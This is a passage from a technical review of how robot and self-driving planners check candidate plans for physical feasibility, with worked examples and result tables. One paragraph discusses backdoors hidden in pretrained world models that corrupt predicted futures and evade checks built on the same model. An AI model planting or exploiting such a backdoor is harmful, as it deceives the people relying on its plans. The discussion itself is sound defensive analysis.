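$$\lambda\,\big[r(a^{\text{adv}}) - r(a^{\text{gen}})\big] > \hat c(a^{\text{gen}}) - \hat c(a^{\text{adv}})$$

The scaling makes $\beta$ independent of the units of cost and residual, but it is sensitive to outliers. If 299 residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and one candidate's residual is 50 above their mean, $\sigma(r)$ rises to about 3, and the penalty on every other candidate falls to about a third.

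### Gains, costs and failures

The table gives success rates with CEM. The method in the middle row uses the same network and data but infers each action separately, as Seo and colleagues do.

| Planner | Wall, one plan | Cube, one plan | TwoRoom, one plan | Wall, replanning | Cube, replanning | TwoRoom, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 39% | 64% | 77% | 88% | 70% | 85% |
| With single-action check | 64% | 71% | 78% | 76% | 75% | 83% |
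| With round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% | 89% | 81% | 87% |

The check added 0.2% to the planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. Training the network took 4.5 and 15 minutes respectively.

The 37-point gain on Wall applies to a single long search. The released replanning procedure stops each search after ten iterations, before the plans deteriorate, and the check made almost no difference in that setting. On Cube, the check added 11 points even with replanning, which is a stronger reason to use it in practice.

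Measurements of individual candidates on Wall support the explanation that the check reduces exploitation. At iteration 10 of ordinary CEM, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs. By iteration 20, this share had fallen to 44%, but with the check it was still 80%. The drop under ordinary CEM is a milder version of the ranking collapse that Liu and colleagues saw under gradient search.

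Other remedies helped less for a single plan on Wall. Stopping CEM at its best iteration gave 56%, and penalising disagreement among five predictors gave 61%. The five predictors may all have learned from the same contradictory positions, in which case they could agree on the wrong movement.

With MPPI on Wall, the check raised success from 56% to 94% for JEPA-WM, the third of the world models, but only from 24% to 55% for DINO-WM. On Reacher, success rose from 37% to 41%. The effect of a block there depends on more than the sum of its joint torques.

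The check can also hurt a planner that has a low adversarial rate. With JEPA-WM on PushT, CEM had an adversarial rate of 6%, and the check lowered its success from 67% to 52%. With DINO-WM on PointMaze, success fell from 100% to 92%. Tian and colleagues found no significant gain for any of the six planners with low adversarial rates and recommend leaving them unchanged. Engineers therefore have to measure the adversarial rate before deciding whether to add the check. This takes about 1,500 executions, 30 for each of about 50 problems, from exactly reproducible starting states, which is easy in a simulator but laborious on a real robot.

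Longer search can still reduce the benefit. On Wall, success with the check fell from 76% after 30 iterations to 65% after 60, though on Cube it rose slightly, from 79% to 82%. With the check, the planner minimises the residual as well as the cost, so it can exploit errors in the inverse-dynamics network too. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that such networks make most of their errors at the edges of the data, where a long search is likely to end up.

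### Bringing actions back into range

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) repairs the actions after the search instead. Its planner, LEAP, starts with proposals from a network trained on expert recordings and improves them by gradient search through a frozen LeWM. It then replaces any action outside its permitted range with the nearest limit, scores the changed plans again, and chooses the best.

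Projecting a plan onto the action limits can make it worse. Suppose two actions, each limited to between −2 and 2, should add up to 3. If the search returns 3 and 0, the projection changes them to 2 and 0, which fall short by 1, even though 2 and 1 would have stayed within the limits and added up to 3. Rescoring reveals the shortfall but doesn't correct it. A search that enforced the limits throughout could have found 2 and 1.

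Across Cube, TwoRoom, PushT and Reacher, LEAP succeeded in 94.8% of trials and CEM in 77.5%. The projection may have contributed little to this difference. Every version of LEAP that Pham and Bera tested included it, so its effect is unknown, and clipping the actions lowered success on Cube and TwoRoom in the earlier experiment. LEAP reached 100% on Cube, compared with 62% for CEM, but it used only one candidate there, so it had nothing to choose between. A good initial proposal, which CEM lacked, is a more likely source of the gain.

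LEAP's score has a second term. A decoder estimates physical quantities such as positions from the last two predicted states and compares them with the goal. This can correct a misleading latent distance, and in a 50-trial comparison it raised average success from 91.0% to 96.5%. But the decoder uses the same predicted states as the rest of the score. If the model predicts that the gripper holds the cube when in reality it will drop it, both terms can still give the plan a good score. Pham and Bera say that neither the terms nor the projection certifies that a plan stays close to the training data.

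### Planning without a collision checker

*Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (Gao, Yang and Kingston, 2026) adapts a classical method that grows a tree of possible futures. The planner picks a state already in the tree, tries an action from it and adds the predicted next state as a new branch. A conventional version also checks each new state for collisions. A learned world model has no separate collision check, because it represents obstacles only by predicting that nothing moves into them.

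In a conventional planner, the collision checker can reject a state inside a wall even if the motion model predicted it. With a world model, a single false prediction can lead the planner to a route that doesn't exist, and no other component rejects it. Gao, Yang and Kingston mention that a separate classifier could learn where to trust the model, but they rely on replanning to correct the model's errors.

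Replanning seems to reduce the harm of long searches. In tests with DINO-WM, CEM solved 44 of 50 problems on Wall with either ten or 30 iterations per search. On PushT, it solved 43 with ten iterations and 46 with 30. The tasks and planning loops differ from those of Tian and colleagues, but the results suggest that an agent can recover from many adversarial plans if it replans soon enough.

Replanning can correct a bad plan only after the agent has carried out part of it, and the new plan can repeat the mistake. If the agent stops at a wall, the next search starts from nearly the same state with the same model, so it may choose the same impossible route.

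On a real robot arm, the best tree planner solved 29 of 30 problems, compared with 23 for CEM and MPPI. The difference was greatest when the arm had to move around a block before pushing it. There it succeeded nine times out of ten, compared with five for CEM and MPPI, which often stalled because the detour didn't lower the predicted cost. These trials support a wider search, but they don't test how well replanning substitutes for a collision checker.

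### When the check shares the evaluator's model

A check that uses the evaluator's world model inherits some of its errors, and how many depends partly on what the check was trained on. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained some world models to make actions easy to infer from their predictions. On PushT, the squared error of the inferred actions fell from 0.17 to 0.01 for predicted transitions, but only from 0.183 to 0.173 for real ones. For several of these models, networks trained to infer actions from predicted transitions failed on real ones, which suggests that the models encoded actions in a way that worked only within their own predictions.

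A round-trip check trained on such predictions could pass nearly every plan, including the false ones. Tian and colleagues avoid this by training $g_\phi$ on real frames with the world model frozen. *FICReg*, which presents a training method for latent world models, uses the same precaution and notes that an inverse-dynamics network trained together with the encoder may adapt to the encoder's shortcuts.

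Even with this precaution, the check depends on the world model's encoder and usually on the same recordings. If the encoder gives a firm grasp and a near miss the same latent state, neither the evaluator nor the check can distinguish them. Errors in the recordings can be just as hard to find. Suppose a faulty log halves every acceleration of the point mass from the first section. A real acceleration of 2 m/s² raises the speed by 1 m/s in half a second, but the log records the acceleration as 1 m/s². The world model then predicts a 1 m/s rise for a planned 1 m/s², and the inverse-dynamics network infers 1 m/s² from that rise. The residual is zero, but the machine gains only 0.5 m/s when it executes the plan.

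Checking consistency also doesn't protect against a bad goal measure. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) found that latent distance stopped rising at about 80 units from the goal and fell beyond about 120, so moving away could lower the planner's cost. The world model's predictions remained fairly accurate well beyond the planning horizon, so a round-trip check could correctly pass a plan that leads the agent away from the goal.

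An attacker who tampers with the world model creates the same dependence deliberately. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pretrained world model can contain a hidden backdoor. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) considers such backdoors especially dangerous because they can corrupt predicted futures as well as immediate outputs. If the evaluator and the check both read those futures, their agreement is weak evidence that the plan is safe. The tests of the round-trip check covered ordinary model errors, so they don't show how it would perform on a compromised model.

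A more independent check needs something the supplied model can't alter, such as force and speed limits in the motor controller or a sensor that stops the arm before contact. A map qualifies only if the positions checked against it come from a separate motion model, because a tampered world model could predict a path that avoids every wall while the planned actions lead into one.

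## Trajectory selection in self-driving cars

A few equations describe a car's motion well in most everyday driving, so engineers can predict it without training a network. A planner can therefore check its candidate trajectories with a motion model that doesn't depend on the evaluator or its training data. This makes driving a good test of how much a feasibility check can help when the dynamics are known.

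### The bicycle model

The usual equations are those of the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. It assumes that each wheel rolls exactly in the direction it points. For a car at position $(x, y)$ with heading $\theta$ and speed $v$, the rates of change are

$$\dot x = v \cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v \sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v \tan\delta}{L}, \qquad \dot v = a$$

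where $\delta$ is the steering angle of the front wheel, $L$ the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and $a$ the acceleration. The path's curvature $\kappa$, which is one divided by its radius, depends only on the steering: $\kappa = \tan\delta / L$.

Trauth, Moller and colleagues (2024), in *FRENETIX*, give a typical set of limits. Their planner rejects a trajectory that exceeds any of these at any time:

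- **Acceleration:** at most $a_{\max}$ in either direction. Above a switching speed $v_s$, the limit for speeding up falls to $a_{\max} v_s / v$. With $a_{\max}$ = 6 m/s² and $v_s$ = 8 m/s, a car at 16 m/s can gain speed at only 3 m/s².
- **Curvature:** at most $\tan\delta_{\max} / L$, the curvature at full steering.
- **Rate of change of curvature:** a fixed maximum, because the wheels need time to turn.
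- **Yaw rate** (how fast the heading changes): at most the maximum curvature times the speed. In the bicycle model, the yaw rate equals curvature times speed, so this limit only repeats the one on curvature.

Many planners also limit jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, or give it a cost, as Frenetix does.

The limit on steering rate matters where a straight path meets an arc. If the front wheels turn at no more than 23 degrees per second, they need about 0.35 seconds to reach an angle of 8 degrees. A car moving at 15 m/s travels about 5 m in that time, so it can't follow a path that switches abruptly from a straight line to an arc requiring that angle.

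Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m takes a curve with a radius of 20 m at a steady 15 m/s (54 km/h). The steering angle is $\arctan(2.8/20)$, or 8 degrees, which is within the 35-degree limit assumed in the table. But the lateral acceleration is $v^2 \kappa = 15^2/20 = 11.25$ m/s², which is more than the 8 m/s² or so that tyres can provide on a dry road.

| Check | The plan needs | The limit | Result |
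|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | 8° | 35° | passes |
| Curvature | 0.05 per metre | 0.25 per metre | passes |
| Yaw rate | 0.75 radians per second | 3.75 radians per second | passes |
| Lateral acceleration | 11.25 m/s² | 8 m/s² | fails |

The plan follows the bicycle equations exactly, so its transition error under that model is zero. A real car would slide towards the outside of the curve, because its wheels would no longer roll in the direction they point. With this much grip, the car can take the curve at no more than $\sqrt{8 \times 20}$, or 12.6 m/s.

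Braking uses up grip too, so checking braking and cornering separately can pass an infeasible plan. At 12 m/s, the same curve takes 7.2 m/s² of lateral acceleration. Braking at 5 m/s² at the same time brings the total to $\sqrt{7.2^2 + 5^2}$, or 8.8 m/s². Each acceleration is below the 8 m/s² limit on its own, but the tyres can't deliver both at once. A friction check also has to account for the road surface. If rain lowers the available grip to 5 m/s², the highest speed on the curve falls to 10 m/s.

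None of the four limits that Trauth and colleagues list covers lateral acceleration, so the plan in the example would pass their kinematic check. Their cost function penalises abrupt changes in lateral acceleration, which may keep the planner from choosing such a plan but doesn't rule the plan out. When they drove a research vehicle with the planner on a test track, its speed usually stayed within 0.025 m/s of the planned speed at moderate acceleration. This supports the equations for ordinary driving, but not for driving close to the limit of the tyres' grip.

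### Generating candidates that a car can follow

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, describe a planner from 2019 that uses the bicycle model to generate candidates. A network turns laser scans and a map into a cost for every position at each of the next few time steps. The planner adds up the costs along each candidate and picks the one with the lowest total:

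$$s^* = \arg\min_s \sum_t c^t(s^t)$$

where $s^t$ is the planned position at time $t$ and $c^t$ the learned cost.

This sum doesn't test whether the car can get from one position to the next, so the planner has to ensure feasibility when it samples candidates.

The sampler draws straight lines, arcs and clothoids. A clothoid is a curve whose curvature changes steadily with distance, like the path of a car moving at constant speed while the driver turns the steering wheel at a constant rate. Each clothoid begins with the car's current curvature. The car starts at its current speed and has a constant acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s².

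Zeng and colleagues call the sampled trajectories physically possible, but they don't describe any limit on lateral acceleration. Their formula gives a clothoid with scale $A$ a curvature of $\pi\xi/A^2$ after a distance $\xi$, and they sample $A$ between 6 and 80 m. With $A$ = 30 m, a car that starts out straight at 15 m/s reaches a curvature of 0.052 per metre after one second. That is slightly sharper than the 20 m radius curve in the example and requires 11.8 m/s² of lateral acceleration.

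The training procedure also uses infeasible trajectories. It pushes the cost of the human driver's trajectory below that of randomly sampled trajectories, 80% of which start from a false state, such as the wrong speed. Zeng and colleagues include these to give the network easy examples to begin with. The infeasible trajectories may also teach the network to assign high costs to positions that the car can't reach in time.

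On 1,000 test scenarios, 0.78% of the plans overlapped with another vehicle within three seconds, compared with 2.21% for the same sampler with a handwritten cost function and 1.72% for a network that imitated human drivers directly. The result with the handwritten cost function shows that good candidates alone don't prevent collisions. Every version of the planner sampled under the physical restrictions, so the experiment doesn't measure how much those restrictions helped.

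### A safety filter on the road

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington et al., 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner that explicitly checks trajectories before scoring them. It generates and checks them with handwritten rules and learns only the scoring. It usually generates between 50 and 150 trajectories that follow the route, with accelerations from −5 to 1.5 m/s². Arcs and straight lines connect the car's current position to the route, and the curvature jumps where they meet. This makes the trajectories only approximately feasible, so the car's controller has to smooth out the jumps.

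The safety filter tests whether the car could still stop after following a proposal for one second. It assumes that the other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s² and that the car, after the first second, gradually increases its braking to 2.5 m/s². The distance to the vehicle ahead must never fall below 1.5 m.

If both vehicles are moving at 15 m/s, the one ahead needs 32 m to stop. The car behind travels 15 m during the first second and about 50 m while braking. If the filter simulates both vehicles until they stop, the car must therefore start about 35 m behind for its proposal to pass the filter. A proposal that accelerates during the first second needs a longer gap. Because the filter checks beyond the next step, it rejects some of the dead ends that transition error misses. It may also reject plans that harder braking would make safe.

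A network then scores the remaining proposals. It learns from a human driver through the probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp r(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp r(\tau')}$$

where $r$ is the score and the sum covers all the proposals. Training raises the probability of the proposal closest to what the driver did.

The filter had its largest effect in training, where it improved the evaluator by keeping unsafe proposals out of its training targets. The proposal nearest to the human's trajectory can be unsafe even if the human drove safely. Removing unsafe proposals before picking the nearest one cut the collision rate in 1,000 simulated scenarios from 3.6% to 0.1%, and tailgating from 4.9% to 1.5%.

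Using the filter during driving had a smaller effect. In 3,000 test scenarios, it lowered the collision rate from 0.3% to 0.1% and the tailgating rate from 1.7% to 0.6%. The progress score fell slightly, from 0.986 to 0.971, and the comfort score from 0.830 to 0.815.

Phan-Minh and colleagues also drove the planner along the Las Vegas Strip with a safety driver. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles with no such takeovers. All other takeovers were in areas where the rules required a human to drive. If undesired behaviour were equally common with and without the filter, a drive of 6.9 miles would have about a one in five chance of showing none. The road tests therefore show that the design can handle real traffic, but they give little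 evidence of whether the filter helps.

### Saving time on collision checks

Frenetix does some of its checking after ranking. Each planning round goes as follows:

1. The planner samples smooth curves that lead to various lateral positions and speeds.
2. It rejects those that violate the kinematic limits.
3. It calculates a cost for each of the rest and sorts them.
4. It checks the cheapest trajectory for collisions and moves down the list until one passes.
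5. It checks that this trajectory stays on the road, and otherwise continues down the list.

This order leaves the slower checks until last. The collision check compares the car's shape with everything around it and covers the area swept between two time steps, but checking can stop at the first trajectory that passes. The cost function also includes an estimate of the collision probability, so the lowest-cost trajectories are likely to pass.

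*RACP* (2024) uses the opposite order and removes colliding trajectories before it calculates any costs. With the same checks and costs, both orders would pick the same trajectory, as the earlier analysis of a fixed pool showed. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses Frenetix to drive its simulated vehicles and describes the planner as if all the checks came first.

Sampling, kinematic checks and cost calculation took 7.9 milliseconds for 800 trajectories on several processor cores, and 29.4 milliseconds on one core. These times don't include the collision checks, so they don't show how much time the order of the steps saves.

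Frenetix succeeded in 1,539 of 1,750 simulated scenarios and collided in 143. It found no feasible solution in 39 and ran out of time in 29. Trauth and colleagues attribute about 40% of the collisions to wrong predictions about other vehicles or to situations in which the other vehicle was at fault. The bicycle model describes only the planner's own car, so a collision check also depends on predicting what other road users will do.

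### Scoring the motion instead of the plan

DriveIRL's offline tests moved the car exactly along its planned trajectory, without a controller or a vehicle model. Such a test can give a good score to a motion the car could never perform. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that avoids this by simulating each plan before scoring it.

A planner receives recorded sensor data and returns a trajectory for the next four seconds. Ten times per simulated second, a controller calculates the steering and acceleration that bring the car closer to the trajectory, and a kinematic bicycle model moves the car accordingly. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The benchmark then scores the simulated motion:

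$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \cdot \text{DAC} \cdot \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC scores the car on avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC on staying within the drivable area, EP on making progress, TTC on keeping enough time before a possible collision, and C on comfort. Each score lies between 0 and 1. A collision with another road user sets NC to zero, so no amount of progress can make up for it.

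Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 10 m/s and plans to move 2 m sideways within half a second. The planned positions miss the van, but the simulated car needs longer to swing out, so it may hit the van and score zero. Because the benchmark scores the simulated motion, it can reject this plan without a separate feasibility check.

But the simulation, like the kinematic check, ignores tyre limits, so its kinematic bicycle can follow the 20 m curve at 15 m/s. The comfort score compares acceleration and jerk with fixed thresholds and should fall to zero, but comfort makes up only two twelfths of the average. If everything else is perfect, the plan scores 0.83. A comfortable plan that makes 60% of the possible progress but is otherwise perfect gets the same score, although a real car could follow only the comfortable plan.

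The planner also can't correct its plan during the four seconds, and the other vehicles don't react to it. *BLUE* (2026) notes that this setup leaves out long-term interaction and errors that build up over repeated planning rounds. The second version of the benchmark has more measures, including compliance with traffic lights and driving direction, lane keeping and two comfort scores (*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, 2026).

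### Choosing from recorded trajectories

A planner on the road can't run the benchmark's evaluation on its candidates, because it doesn't know how the other vehicles will move. Recent planners instead use a network trained to predict the scores. Many of them choose from a fixed set of trajectories, often called a vocabulary. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) is an early example. Its network produces a cost map from camera images, and the planner uses the map to rank a set of template trajectories.

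*Auto-JEPA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of 110,335 trajectories recorded from human drivers. A network takes camera images, the car's last four positions and the route as input, and predicts a latent vector for the coming motion. The planner retrieves the 300 recorded trajectories whose vectors are most similar to the prediction, and a second network scores them for the current scene. On the first version of NAVSIM, this planner scored 91.3 out of 100, compared with about 95 for human drivers.

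Yang and colleagues describe the retrieved trajectories as executable, but a recorded trajectory was feasible only from the speed and steering angle of the car that drove it. If that car was moving at a steady 15 m/s, it reached the first waypoint, 7.5 m ahead, in half a second. A car starting at 5 m/s would have to accelerate at 40 m/s² to reach it in the same time.

More generally, if acceleration is constant between waypoints, a car that starts slower by $\Delta v$ has to accelerate at $4\Delta v$ to reach the first waypoint on time. With a tyre limit of 8 m/s², $\Delta v$ can't exceed 2 m/s. Even then, following the waypoints exactly would be absurd, because a car starting at 13 m/s would accelerate as hard as its tyres allow to 17 m/s at the first waypoint, brake just as hard to 13 m/s at the second, and keep alternating.

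Retrieval probably avoids most mismatches of this size, because the car's last four positions reveal its speed, but it doesn't rule them out. A planner could calculate the acceleration each candidate needs to reach its first waypoint from the car's measured speed, and remove those that exceed the limit. This would take almost no time. A similar test could compare each candidate's initial curvature with the current steering angle.

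Yang and colleagues instead check whether each candidate stays on the road, using a separately trained network that estimates its probability of leaving the drivable area. The planner excludes candidates with a probability above 20% and picks the highest-scoring candidate from the rest. If every candidate fails, it ignores the check and picks the highest-scoring one overall, so the check has no influence in the situations that look most dangerous. Choosing the candidate with the lowest estimated risk would be more cautious, and Frenetix has special emergency and stopping trajectories for this case.

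*DiffVLA++* (2025) also filters candidates before ranking them. It estimates the drivable area from the front camera image, projects the candidates into the image and discards those that fall outside that area. It then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of predicted scores, with weights of 6.0 for driving in the right direction, 4.0 for avoiding collisions and only 0.01 for progress.

*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains the evaluator on the results of bad plans as well as good ones. For each recorded scene, the researchers construct alternatives to what the human did, simulate how a car would track them, and record the scores. The planner, DriveSTA, learns from these results to score 64 candidates, but it learns what to propose only from trajectories that pass a screening.

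The second section considered this remedy as an alternative to a separate check. It is practical here because the simulation supplies labels for plans that nobody drove. But the labels are only as accurate as the simulation. If the simulated car can take the curve at 15 m/s without sliding, the evaluator can't learn from these labels that a real car would slide.

Planners that generate new trajectories can make more basic errors. *FeaXDrive* (2026) shows examples in which a diffusion planner produced sudden spikes in curvature, turns that the car couldn't make, and paths that left the road. The proposed planner penalises unrealistic curvature in training and uses the drivable area to correct the trajectory while removing noise. *FeasibleFlow* (2026) generates the candidates together with a map of where the car can be without leaving the road or hitting something. In its examples, the chosen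 trajectory stays within this area, while an earlier planner's trajectory crosses the road edge or hits the car ahead. Individual examples don't show how often either method still fails.

### Feasible trajectories that mislead a car

A car's feasible plan can still be dangerous if the car is wrong about what others will do. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether another driver could cause such an error on purpose. In its scenario, an attacker drives to mislead the network that predicts other vehicles' movements. The attacker has full knowledge of this network and of the other vehicles' future movements.

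The attack starts from a recorded trajectory of another vehicle. It calculates the accelerations and curvatures that would produce this trajectory in the bicycle model, then changes them step by step to increase the prediction error. Additional terms keep the vehicle close to its original path, away from collisions and within physical limits. Because the attack changes the controls rather than the positions, every trajectory it tries follows the equations of motion.

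An earlier attack took its limits from the nuScenes dataset of recorded drives, where the highest acceleration is over 20 m/s². Cao and colleagues point out that a top sports car reaches only about 10 m/s². The nuScenes figure must therefore come from errors in the recorded positions or in calculating accelerations from them. A feasibility check that takes its limits from the extremes of such data would be far too permissive.

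The table shows the average distance between predicted and recorded positions for two prediction networks, both with a map. The last column gives the share of attacking trajectories that exceeded the curvature limit.

| Attack | Error, AgentFormer | Error, Trajectron++ | Curvature violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 1.88 m | 0% |
| Earlier attack | 2.34 m | 2.53 m | 10% and 12% |
| Earlier attack with realistic limits | 1.88 m | 1.93 m | 0% |
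| New attack, current state unchanged | 2.23 m | 2.48 m | 0% |
| New attack, starting state unchanged | 3.39 m | 3.20 m | 0% |

Realistic limits made the earlier attack almost harmless, but that doesn't show that feasibility is a good defence, because the new attack searched the feasible trajectories more effectively and did far more damage under the same kind of limits. Even when the vehicle had to end up in its original position with its original speed and heading, the new attack raised AgentFormer's error by 0.40 m, compared with 0.05 m for the restricted version of the earlier attack. The last row is less clear evidence, because the attacking vehicle could also change its current state, which may by itself account for some of the error.

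Requiring feasible trajectories therefore limits an attacker's choices but still leaves some. A car that rejected physically impossible observed trajectories would not catch the new attack by checking curvature. A friction check might catch some of the attack's trajectories, because the violation rate covers only curvature and the listed limits apply to speed, acceleration and curvature separately. A trajectory could satisfy each limit and still need more grip than the tyres have, as in the example on the 20 m curve.

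The wrong predictions also affected planning. In 150 attacked scenes, a rule-based planner had 26 collisions when it followed a six-second plan without updating it, and 12 when it replanned every half second. A planner using model predictive control had ten collisions without replanning and seven with it. It left the road in 43 scenes without replanning and 23 with it. Replanning helped because the car received new observations, but the attack was designed to mislead several predictions in a row.

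Cao and colleagues also trained the prediction network on the attack, and report that this made it 54% more robust. Training on the earlier attack's trajectories helped much less, possibly because they were unrealistic. The bicycle model is therefore useful for generating realistic attacks to train on, even though a check based on it can't recognise them.

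## Repairing infeasible plans instead of discarding them

A gate can only filter the candidates that the planner generates. If all of them are infeasible, a gate with a fixed threshold leaves nothing to rank, and the planner needs a fallback, such as the emergency trajectories in Frenetix. Drawing more candidates helps if some of the generator's plans are feasible, but not if every draw repeats the same error. If each plan independently has a 10% chance of being feasible, 99.5% of batches of 50 contain at least one feasible plan. At a 1% chance, only 39% do.

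Video generators can produce such pools, because they learn from internet videos that may show nothing like the machine and its task. Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, used the generator Wan2.1 to make videos that lead from the current image to a goal image. In PushT, the block changed shape, and the agent passed through it or jumped straight to its goal. In Wall, the agent sometimes appeared in two places at once. The researchers then used an inverse-dynamics network to turn the videos into actions, as in UniPi. On PushT, all 50 attempts at each of three distances failed.

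Each attempt used a single video, so the results don't show how often a whole batch would fail. Some of the failures come from the inverse-dynamics network. Even with videos of expert runs, which are feasible by construction, it succeeded in only 52% of the shortest PushT tasks.

A planner can also repair an infeasible plan by looking for a feasible plan close to it. LoMAP does something similar when it pulls maze plans towards recorded routes. The methods below use a model of the dynamics instead.

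### Fitting a video to a world model

The method of Ziakas and colleagues, GVP-WM, encodes the video frames as latent states $z_t^{\text{vid}}$ with DINO-WM. It then searches for states $z$ and actions $a$ that solve

$$\min_{z,\,a}\; \lambda_v \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \left\| \frac{z_t}{\|z_t\|} - \frac{z_t^{\text{vid}}}{\|z_t^{\text{vid}}\|} \right\|^2 + \lambda_g \| z_T - z_g \|^2 + \lambda_r \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \| a_t \|^2$$

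$$\text{subject to}\quad z_{t+1} = f(z_{t-h:t},\, a_{t-h:t}), \qquad a_{\min} \le a_t \le a_{\max}$$

The first term keeps the plan close to the video. It compares only the directions of the latent vectors, because generated frames can produce vectors of unusual length. The second term pulls the final state towards the goal $z_g$, and the third discourages large actions. The constraints require each state to follow from the few states and actions before it according to the world model $f$, and each action to stay within its limits.

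CEM searches over actions alone and lets the model fill in the states. GVP-WM treats the states as variables too, so it can start from the video, which violates the dynamics, and remove the violations gradually. If $d_t = z_{t+1} - f(z_{t-h:t}, a_{t-h:t})$ is the violation at one step, the search adds

$$\mu_t^\top d_t + \frac{\rho}{2} \| d_t \|^2$$

to the objective. On PushT, the weight $\rho$ starts at 1 and nearly doubles after every 25 gradient steps until it reaches a maximum. The multipliers $\mu_t$ accumulate the remaining violations, which lets the search remove them without an infinitely large $\rho$.

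The point mass from the first section shows the effect of $\rho$. Suppose a plan puts the mass at 1.5 m after one step, but the mass can reach at most 0.75 m. If we ignore speed and the multipliers, the search minimises $(x - 1.5)^2 + \frac{\rho}{2}(x - 0.75)^2$. The minimum is at $x = 1.25$ m for $\rho = 1$, 0.88 m for $\rho = 10$ and 0.76 m for $\rho = 100$.

After the search, GVP-WM samples 500 variations of the actions, rolls them out in the world model and picks the one predicted to end closest to the goal. The agent executes the first action and the planner repeats the search from the new state.

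"Feasible" here means feasible according to the learned world model. Every CEM rollout satisfies the same dynamics constraint by construction, so a repaired video is no better protected against model errors than an ordinary CEM candidate. The model probably makes such errors on the Wall task, because Ziakas and colleagues used the released DINO-WM model, and Tian and colleagues found that the recorded positions for this task show only half of the agent's real movement. A plan could therefore satisfy every constraint and still move the agent twice as far as predicted. Replanning after each action limits the effect of such errors.

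### Good and faulty videos

The table gives success rates over 50 trials per task. "Executed directly" means the inverse-dynamics network chose the actions. For the fine-tuned rows, Ziakas and colleagues first trained the video generator on 100 demonstrations of the task.

| Plan | PushT, 25 steps | PushT, 50 steps | PushT, 80 steps | Wall, 25 steps | Wall, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, no video | 74% | 28% | 6% | 92% | 74% |
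| Generated video, executed directly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 14% |
| Generated video, repaired | 56% | 12% | 4% | 86% | 76% |
| Fine-tuned video, executed directly | 10% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned video, repaired | 80% | 30% | 6% | 94% | 90% |
| Expert video, executed directly | 52% | 18% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Expert video, repaired | 98% | 72% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

Repair made many useless videos usable, but the planner could often have done as well without them. On the shortest PushT tasks, CEM succeeded in 74% of trials with no video. GVP-WM succeeded in 56% when it repaired the original generator's videos and 68% when it started from random states and dropped the video term. That difference is only six trials and could be chance, but it gives no reason to prefer repairing a bad video to ignoring it.

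Blurred videos were much easier to repair. Ziakas and colleagues averaged every ten consecutive frames of the expert videos, producing images that match no real state. The blurred videos succeeded in at most 3% of the PushT trials when executed directly, but in 82% of the shortest tasks after repair. A blurred video still shows the right route, so a nearby feasible plan is likely to be good, whereas there may be no good plan near a video in which the block turns into a different shape.

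The video helps mainly as a starting point for the search. On the shortest PushT tasks with expert videos, using the video only as a starting point gave 92%, compared with 62% for using it only in the objective.

In another test, the search kept the states from the video and could change only the actions. Success with fine-tuned videos fell from 82% for the full method (80% in the main comparison) to 12%. Ziakas and colleagues conclude that the generated states are not dynamically feasible. But the same restriction lowered success from 98% to 60% with expert videos, whose states came from a real run. Errors in the world model or the search must therefore explain some of the drop.

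### Projecting from the first state onward

DDAT, the method of Bouvier and colleagues, repairs plans with a simulator of the robot instead of a learned model. In the point-mass example from the first section, it moves one planned state to the nearest reachable one. To repair a whole plan, it must project the states in order from the first step, because the reachable set at each step depends on the state before it.

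Suppose candidate B puts the mass at 1.5 m and 2 m/s after one step and at 2.5 m and 2 m/s after two. The second step is feasible on its own, since the mass only has to keep its speed. But the first projection moves the mass back to 0.75 m, and from there it can reach at most 2 m in the next step, so DDAT has to change the second state as well. If it had projected both states at the same time, each from its original predecessor, it would have left the second state at 2.5 m and created another infeasible jump, from 0.75 m to 2.5 m.

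The chain is also greedy. Each projection picks the state closest to the plan at that step, even if this makes later states harder to follow. In one example, the generator produced a hopper trajectory that almost matched a recorded one. The projected trajectory obeyed the dynamics but drifted far from the generated one, even though the recorded trajectory was feasible and much closer to it.

Bouvier and colleagues try to prevent this by adding a reference state to the projection:

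$$\min_{c}\; \| \tilde s_{t+1} - c \| + \lambda\, \| s^{\text{ref}}_{t+1} - c \|$$

where $\tilde s_{t+1}$ is the planned state and $c$ ranges over the approximate reachable set. In training, the reference is a recorded trajectory. In planning, however, they use the generated trajectory itself. The two terms then measure the same distance, so the minimum is the same as without a reference. The version with a reference did keep the hopper upright for longer, but the improvement may come from another difference, such as when in the denoising process each version starts projecting.

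Other versions of DDAT generate actions along with the states. The simplest discards the planned states and simulates the planned actions. A more elaborate one simulates each action, uses a small network to correct the action based on how far the resulting state is from the planned one, and then simulates the corrected action. Both produce trajectories that follow the simulator exactly. The table gives survival rates when the robots executed whole plans without replanning.

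| Robot | No repair | Simulate the planned actions | Correct the actions, then simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50% | 13% | 72% |
| Walker | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Half-cheetah | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| Quadcopter | 65% | 76% | 87% |

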